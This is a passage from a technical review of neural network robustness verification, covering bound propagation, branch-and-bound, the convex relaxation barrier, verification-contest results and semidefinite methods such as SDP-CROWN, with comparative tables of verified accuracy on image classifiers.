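A sign split also restricts the inputs to those that produce that sign, but plain bound propagation ignores this restriction because its last step maximizes over the whole box. This did no harm for y₁ + y₂, but it loosens the bound for z₁/4 − y₁. In the case z₁ ≤ 0, the objective becomes z₁/4, which reaches 0.5 over the whole box at z₁ = 2, where the case does not apply. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, it becomes −3z₁/4, which reaches 1.5 at z₁ = −2, again outside the case. Splitting therefore gives a bound of 1.5, which is worse than the bound of 0 that the tuned slope proved without splitting.

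*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) restores the missing condition with a multiplier. In the case z₁ ≤ 0, the quantity −βz₁ is nonnegative for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to the objective cannot lower the maximum over the inputs of that case. The objective becomes (1/4 − β)z₁, and β = 1/4 makes the bound 0 again. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, the added term is +βz₁, and β = 3/4 also gives a bound of 0. This is the S-procedure with linear inequalities, so no matrix condition arises. For a neuron deep in a network, the backward pass adds ±β to the neuron's coefficient at that neuron's layer, and gradient steps tune β along with α.

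Earlier verifiers usually used a linear programming solver to handle the sign conditions. Wang and colleagues report that their search is up to a thousand times faster than branch-and-bound with such solvers and times out less often than all earlier methods. They also report generally tighter bounds than typical linear programs give with the same splits. This is possible because they tune the intermediate bounds for each case, which a linear program with fixed intermediate bounds cannot do.

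### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Without splitting, tuning linear bounds cannot improve on the optimum of the triangle relaxation, the limit that Salman and colleagues proved for single-neuron methods. For common activations, even the Lagrangian dual of the unrelaxed problem gives no better bound. Several groups working separately on direct and dual formulations were all approaching this limit, which LP-ALL computes exactly.

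Salman and colleagues also measured how far this limit is from the true percentage. The table covers a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack column gives the percentage of test digits that the network misclassifies or that the attack succeeds on. The other columns give the percentage that the network misclassifies or that the method could not prove safe. The true percentage lies between the figures for the attack and the exact solver, which had an hour per problem.

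| Training, perturbation size | Attack | Exact solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks, 0.03 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Against attacks, 0.05 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 23.3 | 33.1 |
| Against attacks, 0.1 | 15.9 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Normal, 0.02 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| Normal, 0.03 | 20.4 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Against a linear bound, 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

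In the first five rows, solving the relaxation to optimality closes between a quarter and a half of the distance from the fast bound to the exact solver. At perturbation size 0.05 on the attack-trained network, even the best triangle bound leaves about twice as many digits unproved as the exact solver. On colour photographs, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 2 times as large as the certified radius. These networks are tiny, so the gap comes from the relaxation, not from network size or computing power.

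The last row shows why researchers kept working on linear bounds after this result. Linear bounds are nearly tight on networks trained against them, and Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier may matter little if the aim is to train networks that are easy to certify. It matters more for someone who has to certify a network that is already trained.

### Ways past the limit

The theorem does not apply to several linear methods because they use information beyond a single activation and its input range, as the two-neuron box shows.

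A relaxation can treat a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU together, and so use the ranges of the separate inputs. Because x₁ ≤ 1, y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, and similarly y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which is exact. The triangle for y₁ depends on the inputs only through the sum x₁ + x₂, so it cannot express either inequality. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* builds on relaxations of this type. On a standard collection of test networks, its fast propagation algorithm proves more than the best algorithm the barrier permits.

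Multi-neuron constraints bound several neurons jointly. The triangles allow every pair (z₁, z₂) in the square from −2 to 2, but z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂ also lie between −2 and 2, so the possible pairs fill only a diamond. The inequality y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 holds at the diamond's four corners, and therefore everywhere on it, because the left side is convex and the right side is linear. The right side equals x₁ + 1, so this single linear constraint on the two neurons gives the exact linear bound that the triangles missed. As with DeepSDP's pair constraints, the difficulty is choosing which groups of neurons to constrain jointly.

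Cutting planes are extra linear inequalities that every true behaviour satisfies and some relaxed behaviours violate. Each cut enters bound propagation with its own multiplier, as a sign condition does. Branch-and-bound can supply cuts. For example, each unstable neuron can have a variable p that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the verifier has already proved the case where neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, no violation can occur in that case, so the verifier can assume p₁ ≤ p₂ in every other case. The α,β-CROWN verifier uses two families of cuts, one of which it derives this way.

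A more recent addition reuses the linear bound to shrink the region still in doubt. On the full box the chords give y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. If the target is 2.1, this bound proves it for every input with x₁ ≤ 0.1, so the verifier can discard those inputs and recompute the chords on the rest. Repeating the step gives bounds of 2.62, 2.32, 2.12 and 2.01. Five passes prove the target without splitting, whereas branching on squares took 29. The example is unusually favorable because the bound depends on x₁ alone. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses this kind of clipping within branch-and-bound. According to the team's description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, it can more than halve the running time on one hard family of problems, verifying functions that certify a controller's stability.

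### The verification contest

The annual contest is the broadest public test of these ideas. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular sets of problems. Each tool could score up to 100 on each set, relative to the best tool on that set. The "proofs" column excludes problems that a tool solved by finding a violation.

| Tool | Method | Score | Solved | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bound propagation, branch-and-bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 |
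| NeuralSAT | Clause learning over neuron signs, with linear abstractions | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch-and-bound | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, input and neuron splitting | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 |
| nnenum | Star sets, with several levels of relaxation | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and local search, no guarantee | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 |

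Every entrant except SobolBox relies on linear relaxations or exact case splits, since the zonotopes and star sets that some tools propagate through the layers are polytopes. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation within branch-and-bound. When the organisers rescored the results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for rounding errors in counterexamples, α,β-CROWN had the best score on all 16 benchmark sets.

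The 2026 contest grew to 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems on 467 networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank α,β-CROWN first among thirteen tools. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, combines slope tuning, zonotopes, star sets, exact solving and branch-and-bound. SuperSimple uses bounds without splitting. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if the last bound fails. It came ninth, while the top three tools all use splitting.

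No entrant in either year describes using semidefinite programming. This is weaker evidence against semidefinite methods than a defeat would be, because nobody has run a semidefinite verifier under contest conditions. The rules and problems also suit linear bounds. The time limits for one set of problems add up to about six hours, which often leaves a minute or two per problem. The robustness problems mostly use box-shaped input regions, and rarely the Euclidean balls on which Chiu and colleagues saw α-CROWN loosen sharply. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed several of the problem sets.

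Progress under those conditions has been large. ACAS Xu is a family of collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. The original verification took from seconds to days per property and never finished for some. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools also solved every problem on image generators that have 500,000 to 68 million parameters but only five input dimensions.

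Image classifiers with thousands of free inputs are harder. One set uses two residual networks of 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, so the set measures what tuning, cuts and splitting add. Within 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 problems and found violations in 29, leaving 71 open. NNV reported 190 proofs on the same set, but for large networks it has a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. At least 19 of those 190 proofs must be for problems where α,β-CROWN found violations.

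### Does the number of cases explode?

The obvious objection to splitting is that k unstable neurons have up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, and halving the range of each of d inputs just once produces 2ᵈ boxes, too many to check when the input is a photograph. One benchmark in the 2025 contest increases the number of possible sign combinations by rewriting networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same.

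The number of cases can grow exponentially with network size, as copies of the two-neuron example show. With k copies side by side, each with its own two inputs, the sum of the outputs has a true maximum of 2k, while the triangles give a bound of 3k. Each copy can reach 2 in three cases (both neurons on, or either one alone), and any case that covers two of these has a bound of at least 3. To prove 2k by sign splits alone, a verifier therefore has to separate the three cases for every copy, in every combination with the other copies. This takes at least 3ᵏ cases, or about 3.5 billion for 20 copies. Quadratic constraints give a bound of 2.41k from a single program.

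Researchers on the linear side can answer that a better bound removes most of this tree. The pair inequality from the previous example, added once per copy, proves 2k with no splits. More generally, if each split lowers the bound by a fixed amount, the number of cases doubles with each split needed, so halving the initial gap reduces the count to its square root. This is why tuning, cuts and clipping matter so much to a method whose main strength is brute force. Problems in practice are also easier than the worst case. One contest set encodes random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, and three tools solved all 100 puzzles.

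The same arithmetic explains where splitting fails. In the unit-ball tests of Soletskyi and Dalrymple, which used small networks with a wide starting gap, α,β-CROWN's time grew by a factor of six to eight per added input. The search over boxes can also fail on small networks. In the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN left 27 of 180 problems unsolved on classifiers with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, though the time limit was deliberately short. A semidefinite verifier can split too, but it must then solve a full semidefinite program for every case.

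## The case for building semidefinite bounds into bound propagation

A semidefinite verifier is slow because it puts the whole network into one matrix. Chiu and colleagues keep the backward pass of bound propagation and use a semidefinite relaxation only for the constant term that each layer adds to the linear bound. That relaxation is small enough to have a closed-form solution, so their verifier, SDP-CROWN, evaluates a formula instead of calling a solver. They conclude that a verifier can be both tight and fast, at least for Euclidean perturbations. The group has experience with both bound propagation and semidefinite relaxations, since Huan Zhang is an author of CROWN and β-CROWN, and Richard Zhang proved the exactness result for one hidden layer.

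### Why linear bounds are weak on a ball

Bound propagation handles a Euclidean ball exactly in its last step, where it maximises a linear function of the input. It loses tightness earlier, at the ReLUs, because the chords have to hold over the whole box around the ball, as in the two-neuron example. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is a factor of 100 for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

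The cost shows up in the constants. Let the vector z of a layer's n neuron inputs range over a ball of radius r around zero, and let the objective be aᵀReLU(z), with every aᵢ positive. Each chord is y ≤ z/2 + r/2, so the constants add up to

½r(a₁ + … + aₙ) = ½r‖a‖₁.

In the ball, however, the inputs are constrained jointly. If z₁ = r, every other input is zero, and the other neurons' outputs all lie r/2 below their chords. With the same slopes, the smallest constant that is valid on the whole ball is ½r‖a‖₂. When all coefficients equal 1, the constant falls from nr/2 to √n·r/2, and this factor of √n is the most that a better constant can gain at one layer. When one coefficient dominates, ‖a‖₁ and ‖a‖₂ nearly agree, so the box constant is almost as small as the ball constant.

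Splitting helps while the radius is small and few neurons are unstable. Chiu and colleagues argue that more neurons become unstable as the radius grows, and that branch-and-bound can then fail completely.

### A constant from a semidefinite relaxation

Suppose the inputs to a layer satisfy ‖z − ẑ‖₂ ≤ r and the backward pass has reached the objective aᵀReLU(z). Written as an upper bound, the SDP-CROWN theorem holds for any slopes s and any λ > 0:

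aᵀReLU(z) ≤ sᵀz + ½[λ(r² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖ψ‖₂²/λ],  with ψᵢ = max(aᵢ − sᵢ + λẑᵢ, sᵢ − λẑᵢ, 0).

The slopes come from the ordinary backward pass. The only new unknown is λ, one number per layer, and the verifier tunes it by gradient steps along with the slopes.

There is a short elementary proof. For each neuron, a parabola lies above the difference between the ReLU term and its line:

aᵢReLU(zᵢ) − sᵢzᵢ ≤ ½λ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² + ψᵢ²/(2λ) − ½λẑᵢ².

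To check this for zᵢ ≥ 0, we move the term ½λ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² to the left, which leaves pzᵢ − ½λzᵢ² − ½λẑᵢ², with p = aᵢ − sᵢ + λẑᵢ. The part pzᵢ − ½λzᵢ² is at most p²/(2λ), and at most 0 if p ≤ 0. The case zᵢ ≤ 0 works the same way with sᵢ − λẑᵢ in place of p. Summing the inequalities over all neurons and using Σ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² ≤ r² gives the theorem. This is the S-procedure, with the ball as the only constraint that links different neurons.

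Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from a semidefinite program. They split each neuron input into a positive part uᵢ and a negative part vᵢ, at least one of which is zero. The inequality for the ball contains squares of uᵢ and vᵢ but no products of variables from different neurons, so the program needs only one 3 × 3 matrix per neuron. Its dual breaks up into 2 × 2 matrices. The researchers eliminate every unknown except λ by hand, using the fact that such a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries and determinant are nonnegative.

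For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives the constant r‖ψ‖₂, which Chiu and colleagues prove is the smallest valid constant for any choice of slopes. With the chord slopes sᵢ = aᵢ/2, it equals ½r‖a‖₂. In the earlier example with y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit ball, the vector (z₁, z₂) fills a disc of radius √2, so the constant is 1 and the bound is x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. The value 2 is the true maximum, which the quadratic constraints also reached, while the triangles gave 2.41.

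Deeper layers need balls of their own. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and a weight matrix increases it by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. The radius at a given layer is therefore at most the input radius times the spectral norms of all the weight matrices up to that layer. The centre is the value the network computes at the unperturbed input. (The formula printed in the 2025 paper omits the ReLUs from the centre, presumably by a slip, since the ball would otherwise be wrong whenever a neuron on the way is off.)

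Chiu and colleagues work through a network with two hidden layers that computes |ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)|, on a ball of radius 1 around (1, 1). Interval ranges lead to a bound of 2. SDP-CROWN, using a ball of radius 2 at the second hidden layer, gives √2. This bound is again exact, because every point in the input ball has nonnegative coordinates, so the function there is |x₁ − x₂|, which has a maximum of √2.

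### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

The 2025 experiments use nine networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the first 200 test images of each dataset, and one V100 GPU. Chiu and colleagues wanted networks with some Euclidean robustness to prove, so they retrained each one to have a small Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. The product column below gives results for their simplest baseline, which multiplies the spectral norms of all layers to bound the Lipschitz constant from above and compares that bound with the classifier's margin. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add cutting planes to β-CROWN. The ceiling is the share of images that survive an attack, and all figures are percentages.

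| Network, radius | Ceiling | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Product | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 54 | 1.5 | 36 | 41 | 38 | 29 | 32.5 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 84.5 | 0 | 16 | 19.5 | 17 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A, 24/255 | 55.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 39 | 49 |
| CIFAR CNN-B, 24/255 | 59.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 |
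| CIFAR CNN-C, 24/255 | 47 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 36 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR ConvSmall, 24/255 | 52.5 | 6 | 17.5 | 18 | 18 | 33 | 43.5 |
| CIFAR ConvDeep, 24/255 | 50.5 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 31 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 46 |
| CIFAR ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 |

The group features the last row, ConvLarge, most prominently. This network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, 2.47 million parameters, and about 65,500 neurons, counting inputs and outputs. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on it, against 47 for α-CROWN and about 290 for β-CROWN and BICCOS, which mostly reached their 300-second limit. Across the nine networks, SDP-CROWN took between 0.7 and 3.2 times as long as α-CROWN. That is somewhat more than the negligible overhead the group claims, but far less time than a semidefinite solver takes.

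Solving linear programs exactly does not make the linear bounds tight enough. LP-All, which solves a linear program for every neuron, verified 9% of images on the MNIST MLP and 10% on the MNIST ConvSmall. On CNN-C it verified 24.5%, the same as α-CROWN, but took 0.3 hours per image compared with α-CROWN's 5.8 seconds. The chords are too loose here, so better optimisation of the same triangles would gain little.

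The product of spectral norms, which takes about a second to compute for the whole test set, beat every linear verifier on eight of the nine networks. It did well because training penalised those norms. SDP-CROWN builds its balls from the same norms, so the networks suit it too. Their small Lipschitz constants also reduce their accuracy. The MNIST MLP classifies only 79% of clean digits correctly, and the CIFAR-10 networks classify between 51% and 74% of clean images correctly.

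LipSDP, a semidefinite program that estimates the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, improved on the plain product by at most 2 percentage points where it could run. SDP-CROWN was 2 to 10 percentage points better than LipSDP because it uses the range of each image's activations, whereas LipSDP's bound must hold for all inputs.

ConvLarge also had an easier test than the other CIFAR-10 networks, because its radius was a third of theirs. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 8/255 allows one colour value to change by 8 grey levels, or all 3,072 to change by about 0.14 levels each. A limit of 8/255 on each colour value separately would allow changes up to 55 times as large in Euclidean distance.

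### Two kinds of looseness

On networks without this training, the spectral norms multiply to several hundred or more and the balls become useless. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, trace the weakness to two losses. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of possible neuron inputs with a larger, simpler set, and functional loss comes from restricting which linear bounds the verifier may use on that set.

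The 2025 paper contains an example of geometric loss. Its matrix, with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), maps the unit disc to a tilted ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The enclosing disc, of radius 1.62, has 2.6 times the ellipse's area. An axis-aligned ellipse, which SDP-CROWN also allows, still has 1.6 times the area. In a wide layer, the relative excess can be unlimited in some directions. CNN-A, for example, computes 4,096 first-layer neuron inputs from 3,072 colour values, so these inputs fill at most 3,072 dimensions, but an axis-aligned ellipsoid has positive thickness in all 4,096.

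Functional loss arises because SDP-CROWN inherits its slopes from α-CROWN, which chooses them for the box. For example, the maximum of ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) on the disc of radius 1 around (−½, −½) is 0.5, reached at (0.5, −0.5). Each neuron's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its chord has slope ¼, and the chords give a bound of 0.85. The SDP-CROWN constant with this slope lowers the bound to 0.73. Tuning λ cannot lower it further, because both coefficients are positive and the slope of a chord is fixed. If the slope s may also change, s = 0 and λ = 1 give exactly 0.5.

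The 2026 method lets gradient steps choose the slopes freely. This needs no new theorem, since the 2025 formula already holds for any s.

### Keeping the weight matrix

To reduce the geometric loss, the new method keeps the relation z = Wx + b together with an ellipsoid for x, the layer's input vector. If the input set is an ellipsoid, this describes the first layer's neuron inputs exactly. The group calls the resulting set an affine image.

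The parabola argument shows what this involves. Take x = x̂ + d with ‖d‖₂ ≤ r, so that z − ẑ = Wd, and give each neuron its own multiplier λⱼ. The square terms then add up to ½dᵀWᵀΛWd, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λⱼ. The verifier needs a number σ for which this is at most ½σr² for every allowed d, and that holds exactly when

σI − WᵀΛW is positive semidefinite.

This is a linear matrix inequality with one row per input to the layer. Enforcing it at each gradient step would bring back the computational burden of a semidefinite program. SDP-CROWN in effect sets σ to the squared spectral norm of W times the largest λⱼ, which discards all directional information in W.

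The new method uses a condition of intermediate strength. A symmetric matrix is certainly positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. With M = WᵀΛW, it is therefore enough to choose

σ = the largest value, over the rows i, of Mᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Mᵢⱼ| lⱼ/lᵢ,

for any positive numbers lᵢ. This is scaled diagonal dominance, and the verifier tunes the scaling l as well. The full theorem also includes the coordinate-aligned ellipsoid and the neuron ranges, each with multipliers. One setting of the multipliers cancels the matrix M and leaves the earlier ellipsoid bound, so with perfect tuning the new bound is never worse than the old one.

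Diagonal dominance ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries. In a dense random layer with n inputs, n neurons and weights of size about 1/√n, the absolute values in each row of WᵀW sum to about 0.8√n, while the matrix's largest eigenvalue stays near 4. Much of the benefit would therefore disappear in wide layers. Convolutional layers lose less, because two inputs interact only if one convolution window covers both. With a 4 × 4 kernel on a colour image, a row of M has at most 147 nonzero entries out of 3,072, and the graphics processor can compute just those.

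Branch-and-bound works with this bound too. Each sign split adds a β multiplier, and every case starts from its parent's multipliers. The verifier keeps the affine-image multipliers fixed after the first bound, so it computes the slowest term only once.

### Results of the 2026 method

On the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants, the group ran both methods with the same balls and without the affine image. The bounds differ only in that the new method chooses its slopes freely. The table gives verified accuracy in percent, with the average time per image in brackets.

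| Network | Ceiling | SDP-CROWN | New bound | With branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 50.5 | 32.5 | 44 (2.1 s) | 49.5 (8.4 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 84.5 | 81.5 | 84 (1.8 s) | 84.5 (1.9 s) |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 84 | 79.5 | 82.5 (5.1 s) | 82.5 (7.4 s) |
| CIFAR CNN-A | 55.5 | 49 | 51.5 (2.9 s) | 54 (8.7 s) |
| CIFAR CNN-B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 52.5 (6.7 s) | 58 (11.0 s) |
| CIFAR CNN-C | 47 | 42.5 | 45 (3.3 s) | 45.5 (7.1 s) |
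| CIFAR ConvSmall | 52.5 | 43.5 | 47.5 (3.6 s) | 51 (8.0 s) |
| CIFAR ConvDeep | 50 | 45.5 | 47.5 (5.7 s) | 49.5 (7.1 s) |
| CIFAR ConvLarge | 72.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 (7.7 s) | 70.5 (14.3 s) |

On ConvLarge, branch-and-bound leaves a gap of two percentage points, or four of the 200 images, between the share proved robust and the share that withstand the attack. Within the same 150-second limit, β-CROWN and BICCOS each proved 6% of the images robust. These runs used RTX 4090 GPUs, on which SDP-CROWN took 38.5 seconds per image instead of 73, so the times are not comparable with those from 2025.

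The other five networks come from earlier work and were not trained to have small Lipschitz constants. The products of their spectral norms range from 325 to 1,132, compared with 0.8 to 5.1 for the first nine. On these five networks, the new method also uses the affine image, but only on the first layer.

| Network, radius | Ceiling | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | New bound | With branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
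| MNIST CNN-small, normal training, 0.15 | 98 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 (10.1 s) | 86.5 (26.7 s) |
| MNIST CNN-small, attack training, 0.25 | 98.5 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 (4.4 s) | 96.5 (7.0 s) |
| CIFAR CNN-small, normal training, 8/255 | 75.5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 (21.1 s) | 61.5 (40.3 s) |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 (24.6 s) | 49 (49.1 s) |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 (20.9 s) | 42 (43.0 s) |

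β-CROWN was one point below BICCOS on each of these networks, α-CROWN proved at most 5%, and the product of spectral norms proved nothing. On CNN-A-Adv, which was trained against attacks, SDP-CROWN fell below BICCOS, so the 2025 method did depend on its favourable training. The new one depends on it much less. The attack-trained MNIST network has the same architecture as the MNIST ConvSmall of the first group. At a radius of 0.25 the new method verifies 96.5% of its digits, whereas ConvSmall classifies only 87.5% correctly with no perturbation at all.

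This evidence does not yet extend to large networks. The five networks each have two convolutional layers, one hidden fully connected layer and at most about 6,200 ReLUs, a tenth as many as ConvLarge. All of them start with a convolution, so whether the affine image helps when the first layer is fully connected is untested. On CNN-A-Adv, verified accuracy is still 14.5 points below accuracy under attack.

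Both papers also plot the average bound on the classifier's margin as the radius grows and mark where it reaches zero. In the 2025 plots, which average over ten images and nine wrong classes each, the α-CROWN curve on ConvLarge falls steeply, and the SDP-CROWN curve stays closest to the attack curve at every network size. The 2026 plots, which use 20 images, show the effect of each new component. On networks with small Lipschitz constants, all variants with free slopes nearly coincide. On the others, free slopes tighten the bound, the affine image tightens it further, and tuning the scaling l adds a little more, with gains that increase with the radius. The marked radius is not an average certified radius, because a few images with large margins can keep the average positive after the method can no longer certify many others.

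### Against a full semidefinite program

SDP-CROWN keeps very little of the information in a full semidefinite relaxation, which tracks the product of every pair of neurons, including pairs in different layers. SDP-CROWN tracks only one number per layer, the total squared distance from the centre.

The tests compare SDP-CROWN directly with BM-Full, an earlier low-rank solver by Chiu and Richard Zhang, on only the MNIST MLP. BM-Full was too slow for the other eight networks. On the MLP, it proved 53% of images robust in 0.3 hours per image, and SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% in 2.5 seconds per image. The MLP is tiny, with 200 ReLUs, because its 994 neurons include 784 inputs and 10 outputs. Branch-and-bound with linear bounds also beat SDP-CROWN on this network.

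The figure of 53% conflicts with later tests. Chiu and colleagues state that in 2026 they reused the same networks, radii and settings, and only 50.5% of the digits withstood their attack. With 200 images, at least five would have to be both proved robust and successfully attacked. Either the two set-ups differ in some unreported way, or some of BM-Full's bounds are invalid, perhaps because a numerical solver stopped too early.

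If the later upper bound is right, a full semidefinite program could have beaten SDP-CROWN by at most 18 points on this network. Free slopes recovered 11.5 of those points with the same balls, so the missing coupling accounts for at most 6.5. Branch-and-bound then reduced the remaining gap to one point, in about eight seconds per image. Results from one small network don't show how much coupling matters in general, but here most of the loss could be recovered with less computation than a larger matrix would need.

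### Pixel-wise perturbations and outside tests

The method's developers produced all of these numbers and chose the networks and radii. Their baselines are probably not badly tuned, since Huan Zhang helped develop several of them. Outside work has so far offered little to check the numbers against. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) describes SDP-CROWN as much tighter than CROWN and still scalable to deep networks, but that description summarizes the 2025 paper, and the 2026 paper's own problem concerns pixel-wise perturbations.

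The 2026 paper has a theorem for pixel-wise perturbations but no experiment. When the input set is a box, each input coordinate gets its own σᵢ, and the bound contains the sum of the σᵢ instead of the largest. On the two-neuron box, this extension gives x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.41, which matches the quadratic constraints and improves on the triangles' bound of 3. The true maximum is 2. The result of Soletskyi and Dalrymple on wide random networks suggests that a ball could also beat the chords on large boxes in high dimensions. Small boxes are less promising because most neurons are then stable, and the ranges that linear methods already use contain most of the information. The method supports only ReLU networks, so it cannot yet verify controllers that use tanh.

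Maleki and colleagues combine fast and tight bounds differently, by running the fastest verifier first and passing only the images it fails on to the next one. On a digit classifier trained against a semidefinite bound, with pixel-wise perturbations, a linear method proved 14% of the images robust and a semidefinite method 22%. The cascade proved 36% robust in 72 minutes, compared with 156 minutes for the semidefinite method alone. The 36% is exactly the sum of the two shares, which implies that the methods had no proved images in common, although the semidefinite relaxation should be tighter. Maleki and colleagues attribute this to the semidefinite solver, which often failed to converge.

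## Full semidefinite relaxations on trained image classifiers

Comparisons on random networks may not carry over to trained ones, because training changes the weights in ways that could favour either kind of relaxation. Raghunathan and colleagues ran the first comparison on trained classifiers in 2018, using their own semidefinite relaxation, SDR. Over the next five years, several groups made the semidefinite program faster or tighter and applied it to larger networks. These groups consistently found that it proves robustness for far more inputs than a single linear relaxation does on most trained networks, but they rarely compared it with a linear verifier that also splits the problem into subproblems.

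### The first test, 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested SDR on three networks that classify digits, all trained without it. Two have one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these was trained with a penalty on a bound on its gradient, and the other was trained to minimise a linear-programming bound. The third network has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on adversarially perturbed images. The test used 1,000 random digits, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

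SDR proved 80%, 80% and 82% of the digits robust on the three networks, while a linear program with triangle relaxations proved 3%, 78% and 0%. The attack failed on 85%, 82% and 91% of the digits, which gives an upper bound on how many can be proved robust. SDR was within 2 to 9 points of that bound on every network, and the linear program was close only on the second, which was trained for it. A typical digit leaves 20% of the hidden neurons unstable on that network, against 75% on the gradient-trained one. SDR also proved more digits robust than each specialised bound did on its own network, with 80% against 78% for the linear program and 80% against 65% for the gradient bound.

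Solving a semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per digit on a four-core processor, and solving the linear program took about 5 minutes. A stronger attack might narrow the remaining gap by breaking some of the digits that SDR failed to prove robust. Among digits that survived the attack, those SDR failed to prove robust had an average margin of 1.2 over the nearest wrong class, compared with 4.5 for those it proved robust.

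A theorem in the same paper helps explain why the advantage can survive training. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, weight matrix W, no biases and d inputs between −1 and 1, where the objective is the sum of the m activations. The linear bound is at least half the sum of all |Wᵢⱼ|, and the semidefinite bound is at most √(dm) times the largest singular value of W. For random weights of ±1, the linear bound is therefore at least of order md, while the semidefinite bound is at most of order m√d + d√m. For a matrix of all ones, every neuron computes the same thing, and both relaxations give the true maximum, md. The semidefinite bound is therefore tighter when the neurons respond to many different directions. A trained network can lie anywhere between these extremes.

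### A solver built from passes through the network, 2020

Raghunathan and colleagues used a general-purpose solver, which has to store very large matrices. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* presents a solver, SDP-FO, that never writes the matrix down. Its basic bound is simple. Scale each of the N activations (inputs included) to lie between −1 and 1, and let v contain a 1 followed by the activations, so that ‖v‖² is at most N + 1. For any allowed multipliers λ, the S-procedure bounds the objective by

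c(λ) + ½vᵀM(λ)v ≤ c(λ) + ½(N + 1)·max(0, largest eigenvalue of M(λ)).

The right-hand side is a valid bound for any λ, and SDP-FO lowers it by gradient steps. Each step requires the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue. An iterative method approximates it using products of M with vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network. Extra multipliers smooth the search. At the end, the solver computes the eigenvalue exactly, which takes five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for an approximate step.

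On ten digits, the general-purpose solver's bound was on average 0.80 above the value the attack achieved, and SDP-FO's bound was another 0.10 higher. Most of the gap therefore came from the relaxation or the attack, not from SDP-FO's approximation.

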